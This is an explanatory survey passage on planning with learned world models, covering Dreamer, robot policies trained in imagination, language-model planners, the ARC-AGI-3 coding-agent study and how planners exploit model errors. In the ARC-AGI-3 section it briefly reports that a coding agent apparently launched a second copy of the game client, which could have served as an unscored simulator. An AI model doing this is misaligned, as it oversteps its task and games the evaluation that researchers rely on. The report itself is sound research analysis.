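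A single ScaleZero model averaged 39% of the human score across the 26 Atari 100k games, about the same as 26 separately trained models (38%), but its median was lower (16% against 21%). Pu and colleagues also trained one model for 18 control tasks and another for four text adventures, where it did roughly as well as separate models. ScaleZero shows that different games can share a model without much loss, although it still had to learn from rewards in every game.

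## Training a policy inside the model: Dreamer

MuZero's search is most useful during training. Dreamer, a family of agents from Danijar Hafner and colleagues, trains its policy by having it act inside the world model as if the model were the environment, and doesn't use search even during training.

### One round of imagination training

1. Take a moment from recorded experience and encode it as a latent state z₀.
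2. Let the policy choose an action, and let the model predict the next latent state and the reward. Repeat this for a fixed number of steps.
3. Use the value function to estimate the future reward from each predicted state.
4. Combine the rewards and values into a target for each step, called the λ-return.
5. Train the value function to predict these targets.
6. Make actions more likely if they did better than the value function expected, and less likely if they did worse.
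7. Start again from another recorded moment.

Most Dreamer models split the latent state into a memory h and a sampled part z. According to Oh, the memory updates deterministically, with hₜ = H(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁). When the agent has a real image xₜ, it samples z from q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ). In imagination there is no image, so the model samples z from p(zₜ | hₜ) instead. Training pulls p towards q, which teaches the model to keep predicting z without images.

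The rollouts are usually short. *Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (2026) lists a horizon of 15 steps for DreamerV3. Rewards beyond the horizon affect the policy only through the value function.

### The λ-return

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the target as

Gₜ = rₜ + γ[(1 − λ)V(zₜ₊₁) + λGₜ₊₁]

where r is the predicted reward, V the value function and γ the discount on later rewards. The calculation starts at the end of the rollout, where G is simply the value of the last state, and works backwards. The number λ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much the target relies on the rest of the rollout. At 0, the target uses one predicted reward and then trusts the value function. At 1, it adds up every predicted reward and uses the value function only at the end.

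Suppose the cart stands at −1 and earns a reward of 1 for each step that ends at position 2. Early in training, the value function gives 0.5 for position −1, 1 for position 0, 3 for position 1 and 4 for position 2. The policy happens to choose +1 three times. With γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.5, the targets are:

| t | Predicted position | Reward | Value of that position | λ-return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6 |
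| 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0.9 × (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 4.6) = 3.42 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3.42) ≈ 1.99 |

The first target would be 0.9 with λ = 0 and 3.73 with λ = 1. DreamerV3 uses λ = 0.95, which gives 3.52. The correct value of the starting position is 8.1 if the cart goes to 2 and stays there, so all three targets are too low. They are still higher than the current estimate of 0.5, and each round of training moves the estimates closer to the correct values.

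The advantage is the target minus the current estimate. For the first action it is 1.99 − 0.5 = 1.49. This is positive, so training makes the action +1 more likely at position −1. Suppose another rollout starts with the action −1, which leads to position −2, then returns to position −1 and stays there. If the value of position −2 is 0.2, the first target is about 0.28 and the advantage is about −0.22, so training makes that first action less likely.

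### What the finished agent runs

After training, the policy chooses each action in one pass, without search or rollouts. *World Models* describes this as moving the computation for planning into training. The agent no longer needs the part of the world model that predicts the future, but it usually keeps the part that turns observations into latent states, because the policy takes those states as input.

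The policy's weights now encode the objective, so a new goal requires training the policy again inside the model with new rewards. The policy also can't check a doubtful action by predicting its result unless engineers put the predictor back.

### From Dreamer to DreamerV3

The first Dreamer (2019) used the same type of model as PlaNet but replaced its decision-time search with a policy. DreamerV2 (2020) changed the sampled part of the latent state from continuous numbers to a set of categories and applied the method to Atari games. DreamerV3 added techniques that made training more stable, so the same settings worked across very different tasks. A related project, DayDreamer, used the same approach on physical robots.

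DreamerV3's best-known result is collecting diamonds in Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and make tools in a randomly generated 3D world. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) report in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* that it learned this from scratch in 1,400 hours of play, with no human recordings. OpenAI's VPT had reached diamonds earlier, but it used 270,000 hours of web video and then roughly 200,000 hours of play. DreamerV3 had an easier interface, though, because it received a list of its inventory along with small images and could craft an item with a single command, while a human player has to drag objects around a menu.

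All this learning took place online. The policy played the game, the new experience improved the model, and the model improved the policy. The agent could therefore expose mistakes in the model by acting on them. Learning this way is often impractical for a robot or a vehicle, which is why Hafner and colleagues say they tried to reach diamonds using recordings alone.

### Dreamer 4: a policy from recordings alone

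Dreamer 4 learns from 2,541 hours of Minecraft gameplay recorded by paid players, including their mouse and keyboard actions. It does not play the game itself until it is evaluated. Its training has three phases.

The first phase builds the world model. One network compresses each frame into a latent state, and a transformer with 1.6 billion parameters predicts the next latent state from the earlier ones and the actions. It generates each frame by starting from random noise and cleaning it up over several passes. Models of this type often need 64 passes, and the basic version that Hafner and colleagues started from produced 0.8 frames a second on one graphics processor. The finished model needs four passes and produces 21 frames a second, slightly faster than the game itself.

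The transformer predicts the clean frame directly because predicting the change needed at each pass left fine-grained errors that accumulated over a rollout. When it generates video, it receives its own past frames with a little noise added, which makes it less sensitive to small flaws in them.

Before any agent was trained, a person tested the model by trying to carry out 16 tasks inside it, such as building a wall or riding a boat, and completed 14. In the best earlier model of Minecraft, 5 of the tasks could be completed. After the player placed a few blocks, that model tended to generate large structures that the player had not built.

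The second phase adds a starting policy and a reward predictor. Hafner and colleagues used events noted in the recordings, such as mining a log or making a pickaxe, to define 20 tasks and a reward for completing each one. The transformer receives the current task through extra inputs, and small networks use these to predict the player's next actions and the reward. Learning to copy recorded actions is called behaviour cloning.

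Information flows from the rest of the transformer to the extra inputs, but not back. Without this restriction, the model could learn that players who set out to find iron usually find it, and could then predict iron whatever the agent did. This is the error in the bear example, where the recorded choice carried information about a hidden cause. For a similar reason, the prediction loss applies only to evenly sampled recordings, while the cloning loss applies only to stretches where the player completed a task. Training the predictor on the successful stretches would have made it predict success too often.

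The third phase is imagination training. Each rollout starts from a recorded moment, and the transformer stays frozen while the policy and value function learn. This makes Dreamer 4 closer to an attached planner than its predecessors were, since the policy neither collects data for the model nor changes its predictions. The policy minimises

L = (1 − α)/|D⁻| · Σ_D⁻ ln π(a | s) − α/|D⁺| · Σ_D⁺ ln π(a | s) + (β/N) · Σ KL[π(· | s) ‖ π_clone(· | s)]

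D⁺ is the set of imagined steps with an advantage of zero or more, D⁻ is the set with a negative advantage, and N is the total number of steps. The first term makes the actions in D⁻ less likely, and the second makes those in D⁺ more likely. With α = 0.5, the two sets have equal weight. Only the sign of the advantage matters, so the cart's 1.49 and −0.22 would count equally, and tasks with large rewards don't dominate the others. The last term, with β = 0.3, penalises the policy for moving away from the cloned one, which keeps it close to the behaviour people showed in the recordings.

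### Success at each milestone

Hafner and colleagues ran 1,000 episodes of 60 minutes, each in a new world with an empty inventory. The agents saw only the screen and acted through the mouse and keyboard. People who know the game take about 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions, to find a diamond.

The table compares five agents. The VPT version learned from web video without playing the game. "Cloning from scratch" is a new network trained to copy the paid players, and "Gemma 3" is Google's vision-language model of that name, trained to do the same. "World model, cloning only" is Dreamer 4 before its third phase.

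| Item | VPT | Cloning from scratch | Gemma 3 | World model, cloning only | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 84.3% | 97.3% | 98.5% | 99.6% | 99.1% |
| Planks | 65.3% | 95.7% | 98.3% | 99.6% | 98.9% |
| Crafting table | 4.7% | 93.5% | 97.2% | 99.1% | 98.5% |
| Stick | 52.6% | 95.0% | 97.7% | 98.9% | 98.7% |
| Wooden pickaxe | 0.0% | 86.5% | 94.1% | 97.3% | 96.6% |
| Cobblestone | 6.9% | 83.9% | 91.6% | 97.2% | 95.9% |
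| Stone pickaxe | 0.0% | 53.8% | 76.7% | 89.4% | 90.1% |
| Iron ore | 0.1% | 26.5% | 46.3% | 62.9% | 66.7% |
| Furnace | 0.0% | 16.2% | 42.4% | 51.1% | 58.1% |
| Iron ingot | 0.1% | 4.3% | 22.5% | 27.8% | 39.5% |
| Iron pickaxe | 0.0% | 0.6% | 11.2% | 16.9% | 29.0% |

Only Dreamer 4 obtained diamonds, in seven of its 1,000 episodes, making it the first agent to do so after learning only from recordings. Success rates for the iron pickaxe show more clearly what each part contributes. Starting from the world model raised the cloned policy's rate from 0.6% to 16.9%, and imagination training then raised it to 29.0%. Most of the improvement over plain cloning therefore came before the policy had practised in the model. Learning to predict video evidently gave the network an understanding of the game that helped it choose actions, more so than Gemma 3's much broader training did.

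Imagination training helped most with the late items and barely helped with the early ones, where cloning already succeeded nearly every time. It also made the agent faster, cutting the average time to get iron ore in successful episodes from 14.3 minutes to 9.9. This speedup is to be expected, because imagination training discounts later rewards and cloning does not.

The agents other than VPT also had help with the long-range plan, since they were given a fixed list of 25 instructions during the evaluation, from collecting ten logs to mining diamonds. Without a task input, the cloned policy built on the world model made an iron pickaxe in only 0.1% of episodes. The instructions mattered at least as much as the imagined practice, and they make the comparison with VPT less even than it looks. They serve the same purpose as the intermediate images that people supplied to V-JEPA 2-AC.

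Hafner and colleagues acknowledge that the model is far from a full copy of Minecraft. Its memory covers only 9.6 seconds, so a place may look different if the player turns back to it after a longer time. Items in the inventory are sometimes unclear or change into other items. Both weaknesses probably matter more for late milestones, which depend on finding the way through caves and having the right materials. Dreamer 4 also relied on recordings with action labels and logged events, though the model can learn to follow actions when only a small share of the video is labelled.

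Ryu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used video prediction differently in *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models*. They trained one model to predict what an expert doing a given task would see next, and a second network to work out which action leads from the current frame to the predicted one. Trained on recordings with action labels, their agent, Mirror, obtained diamonds nearly eight times as often as Dreamer 4, which would be in about 5% of episodes if the comparison is with the published 0.7%.

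Mirror's video model, a passive forecaster, does much of the planner's work because it determines what should happen. Ryu and colleagues argue that this division of labour is better because ordinary video contains plenty of knowledge about how to do tasks, whereas Dreamer's policy has to learn it from recordings that include actions, which are scarce. However, Mirror depends on expert video of the task, while imagination training can, in principle, find behaviour that nobody recorded.

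AI systems can do more in Minecraft than these two results show. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (2026) reports a complete win by language-model agents that ran programs, and cites another project whose agent called 37 high-level game tools. The diamond task is still a useful test of whether an agent can learn long tasks from recordings and carry them out with a mouse and keyboard.

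### Robot policies trained inside learned models

Training in imagination is more useful for robots than for game-playing agents, because real attempts are slow and can break things. Most robot work from 2025 and 2026 starts with a policy that imitates human demonstrations and then improves it inside a learned model, as Dreamer 4 does in its third phase.

Han and Yilmaz (2026) give an unusually complete account of one such experiment in *Enhancing Policy Learning with World-Action Model*. The experiment uses CALVIN, a simulated table where a robot arm opens drawers, moves a slider and switches lights. They trained a DreamerV2-style model on six hours of undirected play by a human operator, then froze it. For each of eight tasks, they trained a policy to copy 50 demonstrations and a classifier to recognise success from the model's latent state.

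The policy was then trained entirely inside the frozen model. In each of 800 rounds, it generated 50 imagined rollouts and received a reward when the classifier judged the task complete. It was then updated with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that limits how much one update can change a policy. An extra penalty kept the policy close to the demonstrations.

After this training, the policies succeeded 92.8% of the time on average in the real simulator, and 100% of the time on two tasks. DiWA, an earlier system that used the same procedure with an ordinary DreamerV2 model, reached 79.8%. The new model differs from DiWA's in that it has to recover the action from successive frames, which is similar to the repair by Strohm and colleagues. The gain from imagined practice itself is less certain. It is about 22 or 31 percentage points, depending on whether the cloned policies averaged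 71.2%, as the paper's abstract reports, or 61.7%, as its per-task results show. Each cloned policy also had only 29 test episodes per task.

Training inside a model has also helped physical robots. *World-Gymnast* (2026) improves a vision-language-action (VLA) policy, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The policy acts inside a video model, and a vision-language model judges from the generated video whether it succeeded. On a real robot, the resulting policy succeeded up to 18 times as often as one trained further on demonstrations, and up to twice as often as one trained in a hand-built simulator. A factor of 18 is possible only when the baseline rarely succeeds.

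In *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026), reinforcement learning with feedback from a world model raised the average success rate on four real-robot tasks from 43.4% to 75.1%. The gain was largest on a task with a cup, from 33.3% to 83.3%, and smallest on one with a toy duck, where the original policy already succeeded 95% of the time.

Gains in simulation are often smaller. In *WISE* (2026), two VLA policies improved by about 10 and 8 points across five tasks. *HaWMPO* (2026) compared three methods that train a policy inside a fixed model, and all three beat the original policy by 8 to 15 points. The best one accounts for "hallucinated" rollouts, in which the model shows something that would not really happen.

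Training a policy inside the model can also make the policy worse. *VLAW* (2026) alternates between improving the model and improving the policy, and reports consistent gains on several tasks that involve contact with objects. When *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) reproduced the procedure on another simulated task, the success rate fell from 59% to 46% after one round and to 14% after two. One task isn't enough to refute the original result.

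### How the model's errors enter the policy

Replanning limits the damage from a mistaken prediction, but in imagination training the mistake becomes part of a training target. Suppose the cart's model wrongly predicts a reward of 1 at position −2. For the rollout that began with −1, the first target rises from 0.28 to 1.28 and the advantage from −0.22 to 0.78, so training makes the wrong move more likely.

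The error also spreads to other rollouts. Training on the inflated target raises the value function's estimate for position −1, which raises the targets of rollouts that pass through −1, including ones that never reach −2. When the real cart later moves to −2 and receives no reward, the policy has no prediction to compare with the result, so it makes the same move the next time.

Imagined practice also leads the policy towards such errors. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* explains that the states in the rollouts change as the policy changes, and a fixed model is least reliable in states that only the changed policy visits. *WoVR* (2026) describes how errors build up in long robot rollouts until the model shows a success that did not happen, and the policy learns to produce more of these false successes. To reduce this problem, it starts rollouts near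 the decisive moments of a task, such as a grasp, so that fewer predictions come before them.

The penalty for departing from the cloned policy gives Dreamer 4 and Han and Yilmaz's robot some protection, because it keeps the policy near recorded behaviour, where the model has data. It also limits how much the policy can improve. MuZero can correct its model by playing real games, but an agent trained only on recordings cannot.

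A policy can seem to do well inside the model while it gets worse at the real task. *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (2026) trained a policy for a battle game between two teams of five heroes, using imagined games of 1,400 time steps. The best version won 70.2% of real games when playing one of the two sides, so very long rollouts can produce a policy that works. But during training the policy also learned to avoid fighting, and its real wins fell along with its kills and deaths. Only real games revealed the decline, and the researchers then used those games to retrain the model on the situations the new policy was creating.

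## Planning with language models and written programs

A language model predicts how a text continues, so it can serve as a world model when words can describe the situation, the action and the result. Suppose a prompt reads: "The red block is on the table and the robot's hand is empty. The robot picks up the red block. What is the situation now?" To answer correctly, the model must predict the next state. The action is part of the text, so the model needs no new input for it. V-JEPA 2-AC needed a new predictor and about 62 hours of robot recordings to take actions into account.

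A planner can then use the model like this:

1. Describe the current situation and the goal.
2. Ask the model for several possible actions.
3. Ask what the situation would be after each one.
4. Score the predicted situations, either with a rule or by asking the model how close each one is to the goal.
5. Execute the best action, or search further by repeating steps 2 to 4 from the predicted situations.

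*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of text-based world models, calls the middle steps "propose–simulate–score". Anyone who can query the model can run this loop, so it matters for question-answering predictors such as Scientist AI.

As the bear example showed, a model can accept an action as input and still predict its result wrongly. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) found that language models misjudged the effects of actions that nobody had taken in the recorded events. Models trained further on such records did much better when they were also given the other players' actions, so part of the difficulty was guessing what the opponents would do.

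### RAP: tree search over sentences

RAP (Reasoning via Planning) is an early system of this kind, described in *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao, Gu and colleagues, 2023). It is built from LLaMA-33B, an open language model from Meta, without further training.

One test of RAP was Blocksworld, a puzzle in which a hand moves up to five blocks, one at a time, into the required stacks. RAP lists the legal moves using the puzzle's rules. LLaMA predicts which facts a move changes, and RAP updates its description of the blocks. The reward for a move combines the probability that LLaMA gives it with the number of goal conditions that the predicted state meets. Like MuZero, RAP uses Monte Carlo tree search, but it has no trained value function, so each simulation continues until the puzzle is solved or reaches a depth limit.

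The table shows how many puzzles each method solved, grouped by the number of moves needed. In the first three rows, the language model simply writes out a plan step by step.

| Method | 2 moves | 4 moves | 6 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-33B, one plan | 17% | 2% | 0% |
| LLaMA-33B, any of ten plans correct | 23% | 7% | 0% |
| GPT-4, one plan | 50% | 63% | 40% |
| RAP, 10 rounds of search | 100% | 86% | 26% |
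| RAP, 20 rounds of search | 100% | 88% | 42% |

LLaMA hardly improved when given ten attempts, so RAP's advantage is not just from having more tries. In one puzzle, LLaMA first put the orange block on the red one, which met one goal but blocked another. RAP began the same way, but its search tried other moves and found a plan that worked. But RAP also had a list of legal moves and a count of the goals met, which the other methods lacked, so the table doesn't isolate the benefit of search.

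RAP's advantage was smaller in school mathematics, where an action is a sub-question and LLaMA had to evaluate its own steps. RAP's best line of reasoning was correct for 48.6% of problems, compared with 46.8% for a simple vote among ten ordinary answers. Self-evaluation worked better in logic puzzles, where the share of fully correct proofs rose from 64.8% to 78.8%.

### WebDreamer: imagining a page before clicking

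An agent on a website often cannot search by trying things out, because a click may submit an order or create an account. Researchers can reset a private copy of a site and try another branch, but they can't reset a live one. *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents WebDreamer, which predicts the result of each click instead.

In one example, the agent considers clicking "Office Products", clicking "Electronics" or typing "Disk" into the search box. A language model first removes proposals that seem irrelevant. It then describes how the page would change after each remaining action, and scores the result as complete (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0). The agent averages several scores for each action. "Electronics" gets the highest average, 0.8, so the agent clicks it, looks at the real page and repeats the process from there.

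With OpenAI's GPT-4o in every role, WebDreamer completed 37% of 100 tasks on live websites, compared with 26% for an agent that acted without simulation. On a second set of 104 live tasks, WebDreamer completed 25.0% and the other agent 20.2%, a difference of only five tasks. On private copies of three sites, the agent without simulation succeeded 17.6% of the time and a tree search with real clicks 26.2%. WebDreamer succeeded about 23% of the time, so using predicted pages gave more than half the benefit of using real ones.

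Gu and colleagues tested whether the simulation helped by removing it and having the model score the proposed actions directly. This improved results on the shopping tasks only slightly and fell well short of the full system, which is good evidence that the predictions themselves helped, beyond the benefit of having the model evaluate each action before taking it.

WebDreamer worked best when it looked one step ahead. With two or three steps, it still beat the agent without simulation, but by less. When the model had to propose a second action, it tended to pick one that looked useful for the task even if the predicted page didn't offer it. Every branch then seemed to make progress, so the scores no longer separated good clicks from bad ones.

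### Rehearsing tool calls in 2026

More recent systems apply the same idea to software tools. *Seer* (2026) compares possible tool calls by predicting their responses before running any of them. *MCP-Cosmos* (Ganapavarapu and Patel, 2026), which is unrelated to Nvidia's Cosmos, tests this approach more fully. Its agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting language models to external tools. An agent first plans a whole sequence of calls, using a language model to simulate each response. It then runs the chosen sequence with the real tools and writes its answer.

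The best version used tree search, with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b as both planner and world model. On 24 tasks that required tools from two or three servers, it raised the overall score from 36.1 to 44.8 out of 100. This score averages three components, and almost all the improvement came from the choice of tools and their settings, which rose from 36.4 to 60.3. The score for meeting the task's requirements fell from 46.8 to 32.8.

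The comparison agent saw each real response before choosing its next call, so it could recover from mistakes. Ganapavarapu and Patel left out plan revision to save money, so the simulating agent followed a plan fixed in advance. It therefore lacked the feedback that lets model-predictive control work with an inaccurate model. The experiment can't separate the value of simulation from the harm of acting without feedback. WebDreamer's results suggest that simulation does better when the agent replans after every real step.

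An agent may also fail to use an available world model. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) reports that many agents seldom called a simulator provided as an optional tool, even when it improved their predictions. Seldom using the simulator was more common with larger or more capable models.

### Writing the world model as a program

Sentences are an awkward format for long searches. The model may answer the same question differently each time, and every prediction requires another run of a large network. A coding agent, which is a language model that can write and run software, can instead write the rules of the environment as a program:

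1. The agent tries some actions and records what happens.
2. It writes a program that takes a state and an action and returns the next state.
3. It replays the recorded actions in the program and compares the predictions with the record.
4. It corrects the program wherever they differ.
5. It runs an ordinary search over the program to find actions that reach the goal.

Suppose an agent has written the program "next position = position + action" for the cart. It then records that the action +1 at position 5 leaves the cart at 5, but the program predicts 6. The agent could add an exception for that one case, or a rule that the position never exceeds 5. Both repairs fit the record, but if the cart also had an action of +2, the exception would predict that using it at position 4 leads to 6, and the rule would predict 5. The rule is the better guess because it suggests a wall, but only another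 experiment could confirm it.

The earlier systems WorldCoder and Code World Models use language models to write and repair Python programs of this kind. *Mind-Studio* (2026) does this for video games and checks the program's predictions against the real game pixel by pixel.

### The ARC-AGI-3 study

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to work out what the actions do, what the rules are and how to win. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, had already built an agent that wrote programs to model these games, but could not tell which of its parts were responsible for its performance. In June and July 2026, he compared four versions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent:

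- The text version had to keep a written description of the game.
- The program version also had to maintain a runnable model of the game and code for planning with it.
- The simplification version added regular prompts to replace special cases with general rules.
- The verification version added a fixed format for the model and programs for testing it. One test replayed every recorded attempt and required the model to reproduce each settled 64 × 64 frame exactly. Another checked that the planner's solutions to completed levels worked in the model.

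Each version played 25 public games once with each of two OpenAI models, at two reasoning-effort settings. The score is higher for completing levels in fewer actions, relative to people playing for the first time.

| Model and effort | Text | Program | With simplification | With verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
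| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |

On its own, requiring the explicit model and planner lowered the score in three of the four settings, by up to 7.7 points, and raised it by about 4 points in the other. The simplification prompts helped in every setting except the weakest. The verification version scored highest in every setting, beating the text version by between 2 and 13 points. The underlying language model and its effort setting made a larger difference, with the average score across all four versions rising from 34 in the weakest setting to 73 in the strongest.

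This fits the idea that a program is useful for planning only after the agent has tested it against experience. But Rodionov did not test verification without simplification, and the verification version also received templates and other software, so replay may not explain all of the gain. No version separated the model from the planner. The text version could also write short scripts at any time, so the study measures the value of maintaining a world model as a program, not the value of using code.

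Rodionov then ran updated text and verification versions with a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol. At extra-high effort, the verification version completed all 183 levels and the text version completed all but five. At maximum effort, both completed every level, the text version in 10,111 actions and the verification version in 7,758, compared with 17,135 for the human baseline. A strong enough coding agent evidently doesn't need a persistent program to solve these games, though having one still saves actions. The games were public before GPT-5.6 Sol came out, so its training data may have included material about them.

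A tested program can still leave the agent stuck on a wrong idea. In one game, the verification version with GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort scored 4.8, while the text version scored 90.6. Rodionov attributes this to "tunnel vision" in that run, because the same version scored much higher on the game in the other settings. With only one run per game, the study can't show how often this happens.

Coding agents may also find a world model they did not write. During earlier development, an agent apparently started a second copy of the game client, which it could have used as an unscored simulator with perfect predictions. Rodionov blocked this before running the study.

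### One network in several roles

In the robot systems, the planner is a separate piece of software that engineers can identify and remove. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) points out that in RAP, a single language model proposes actions, predicts their results and provides rewards. Only the prompts and the search program distinguish these roles, and further training can make the search program unnecessary.

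In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) trained a single 2.7-billion-parameter network on chess and three other board games, all written as text. Depending on the command in its input, the network gives the position after a move, estimates each move's chance of winning, or names the best move. They first connected it to an external tree search that used the network's predictions in place of the game's rules. With this search, the network played chess at grandmaster level while considering roughly 100 to 1,000 moves per decision.

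The network also learned to carry out a search in its own output, by training on search trees up to three moves deep, written out as text. Given a depth and a number of moves to consider, it writes down the branches, evaluates the final positions, carries the results back to the start and chooses a move. In one chess position, the move the network ranked highest without searching was not the only winning move, but its written search found that move. Play improved steadily as the network was allowed to search more.

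*The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning* (2026) likewise trains language models to search within their written reasoning, following one branch to its end before trying another. In these cases, researchers deliberately trained the models to plan. The board-game network, for instance, learned from moves that game-playing programs had evaluated and from worked examples of search. Its ability to search is therefore weak evidence that a predictor trained only on records of games would learn to search on its own.

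### Training a model to forecast before it acts

In *Internalizing the Future*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter language model to write a short forecast before each action. The forecast describes what the model predicts will happen and gives a percentage chance of success. The model predicts only one future at a time, so this is a simpler form of planning than searching over alternatives.

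Training had three stages. The first inserted forecasts into a very large collection of recorded agent behaviour. Another language model had written them with access to what happened later in each recording, and had guessed the chances of success. The second stage taught the model to produce forecasts in a fixed format. The third used reinforcement learning, with rewards for completing the task, for predicting milestones that later occurred, and for stating an accurate confidence q:

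R = I − (q − I)²

where I is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A correct answer with 80% confidence earns 0.96, and a wrong one with the same confidence earns −0.64. Lowering the confidence to 10% reduces the penalty for a wrong answer to 0.01. Because the policy also earns a reward for high confidence, the penalty is needed to stop the model from simply claiming that every plan will succeed.

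The table gives average accuracy on seven sets of questions that the agent answered by searching Wikipedia. All five versions had reinforcement learning.

| Forecasts in the first stage | Writes forecasts when acting | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 46.1% |
| No | Yes | 47.0% |
| Yes | No | 45.2% |
| Yes | Yes | 49.1% |
| Yes | Yes, with rewards for their quality | 50.6% |

Teaching the format alone added less than a point, and the first stage alone did not help. Zhang and colleagues call this a "format-capability gap", because a model can learn to write what looks like a forecast without learning to predict well. The two kinds of training worked better together, though the overall gain was still under five points. In competition mathematics, average accuracy rose from 28.0% to 29.5%. Zhang and colleagues mainly compared their agents with other trained agents, so the results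 do not show whether explicit search would have done better.

### Lookahead and training measured on the same agent

*Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures both approaches from the same starting point in ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks such as cleaning a plate and putting it in a cabinet. The policy, the world model and the value function were small additions to copies of the same 4-billion-parameter language model. The value function estimated the policy's chance of completing the task from a given state.

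In the first experiment, the policy stayed fixed and proposed four actions at each step. The agent then chose among them in different ways:

| How the agent chose | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Take the first proposal | 54.4% |
| Take the most frequent proposal | 56.9% |
| Value results predicted by the original language model | 61.7% |
| Value results predicted by a trained world model | 66.4% |
| Value the real results, from a copy of the game | 70.4% |

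Even the original language model was a useful simulator, and training it closed about half of the remaining gap to the real game. The trained model's predictions were almost always exact when the result followed from what the agent had already seen. When an action revealed new objects, they were exact only 26% of the time, because the model had to guess what those objects were, such as the contents of an unopened cupboard.

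Gao and colleagues then used the same comparisons to train the policy. At each step of 500 new games, they chose the action with the best predicted result as the one to imitate. After one pass through these data, the policy acting alone improved from 57.1% to 65.3%. Training it on the most frequent proposals instead left it at 56.9%, so the improvement came from the predicted consequences.

The lookahead agent reached 66.4% and the trained policy 65.3%, a difference within the margin of error of a few points. One round of training captured nearly all the benefit of looking one step ahead. The experiment doesn't show whether training could replace a deeper search as easily, and MuZero's results in Go suggest that it can't in some tasks.

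The complete method, WM-PPO, repeats this process throughout training. With a similar amount of real play, it reached a success rate of 87.5% on ALFWorld, compared with 63.5% for ordinary reinforcement learning. On ScienceWorld, a harder set of text-based science tasks, it reached 52.9%, compared with 39.3%. Like Dreamer's, the finished agent chooses its actions without simulating their results.

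## When the planner exploits the model's mistakes

A planner executes the plan with the best predicted result, so it is likely to choose a bad plan that the model overrates. Choosing actions that score well only because the model is wrong about them is called model exploitation. Optimistic errors cause most of the harm, because when the model underrates a good plan, the search can often find another that is nearly as good.

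### Why the chosen plan disappoints

*Search or Scoring?* writes the predicted cost of an action sequence a as

c(a) = c_real(a) + ε(a)

where c_real(a) is the cost of the outcome that really follows and ε(a) is the prediction error. A negative error makes a plan look better than it is. Suppose ten plans all have a real cost of 1, and the errors are random with a standard deviation of 0.1. The lowest of the ten predicted costs will be about 0.85 on average, although no plan costs less than 1. This effect is the optimiser's curse. The errors average zero over all the plans, but not over the plans that win.

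The resulting loss has a limit. Let â be the chosen plan and a* the plan with the lowest real cost. Since â has the lowest predicted cost,

c_real(â) + ε(â) ≤ c_real(a*) + ε(a*), and so c_real(â) − c_real(a*) ≤ ε(a*) − ε(â).

The loss therefore can't exceed the difference between two errors. With N candidates and random errors of typical size σ, the expected loss is at most

2σ√(2 log N)

where log is the natural logarithm. With σ = 0.1, the numbers are:

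| Candidates | Average underestimate of the winner's cost, if all plans are equally good | Limit on the expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.43 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 0.74 |
| 10,000 | 0.39 | 0.86 |

Increasing the number of candidates from 10 to 10,000 only doubles the limit, and halving σ would cancel that increase. Here σ measures only the part of the error that differs between candidates, since an error they all share doesn't change their ranking.

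The proof assumes that the errors average zero, don't depend on the real costs, and played no part in the choice of candidates. CEM breaks the last assumption because it draws each new batch around the plans that scored best in the previous one. If those plans scored well because of the model's errors, the search moves towards those errors. The formula is therefore only a guide to what to expect from a planner.

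A low average prediction error does little to stop a planner from exploiting the model's mistakes. Suppose a model badly overrates one plan in a thousand. This would barely affect its average error on typical recordings, but a search through 9,000 plans would include about nine overrated ones. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (2026) proves that a planner's loss depends on the largest gap between predicted and real cost among the plans it considers.

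*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) examines whether an imperfect model can be safe to optimise. It defines a model as exploitable if one policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in reality. It proves that, for large sets of policies, essentially every model is exploitable unless it reproduces the real ranking exactly, or all policies score the same in the model or in reality. The theorem shows only that a reversed pair exists. Both policies may be too poor for any planner to choose, or they may differ very little in value. Under a looser definition with some tolerance, exploitation is avoidable within a short enough horizon.

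### Did the search fail, or the score?

When a plan fails, the search may never have tried a good one. In that case it helps to search more. Or the model may have preferred a bad plan to a good one, and more search may only turn up more bad plans that look good. *Search or Scoring?* separates these cases with a known solution, usually the recorded actions that produced the goal image. The researchers computed the planner's own cost for this solution and compared it with the costs of the candidates that CEM had evaluated:

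- In a search failure, the known solution has a lower predicted cost than every candidate, so CEM would have preferred it if it had tried it.
- In a scoring failure, at least one candidate has a predicted cost as low as the known solution's.

They first checked the method on 64 PushT tasks with DINO-WM by executing 900 of the 9,000 candidates for each task in the simulator. CEM failed 20 tasks. A perfect choice among the executed candidates would have solved only three of them, and in the other 17 the model ranked the known solution above all 900. The two measurements therefore agreed on every failure.

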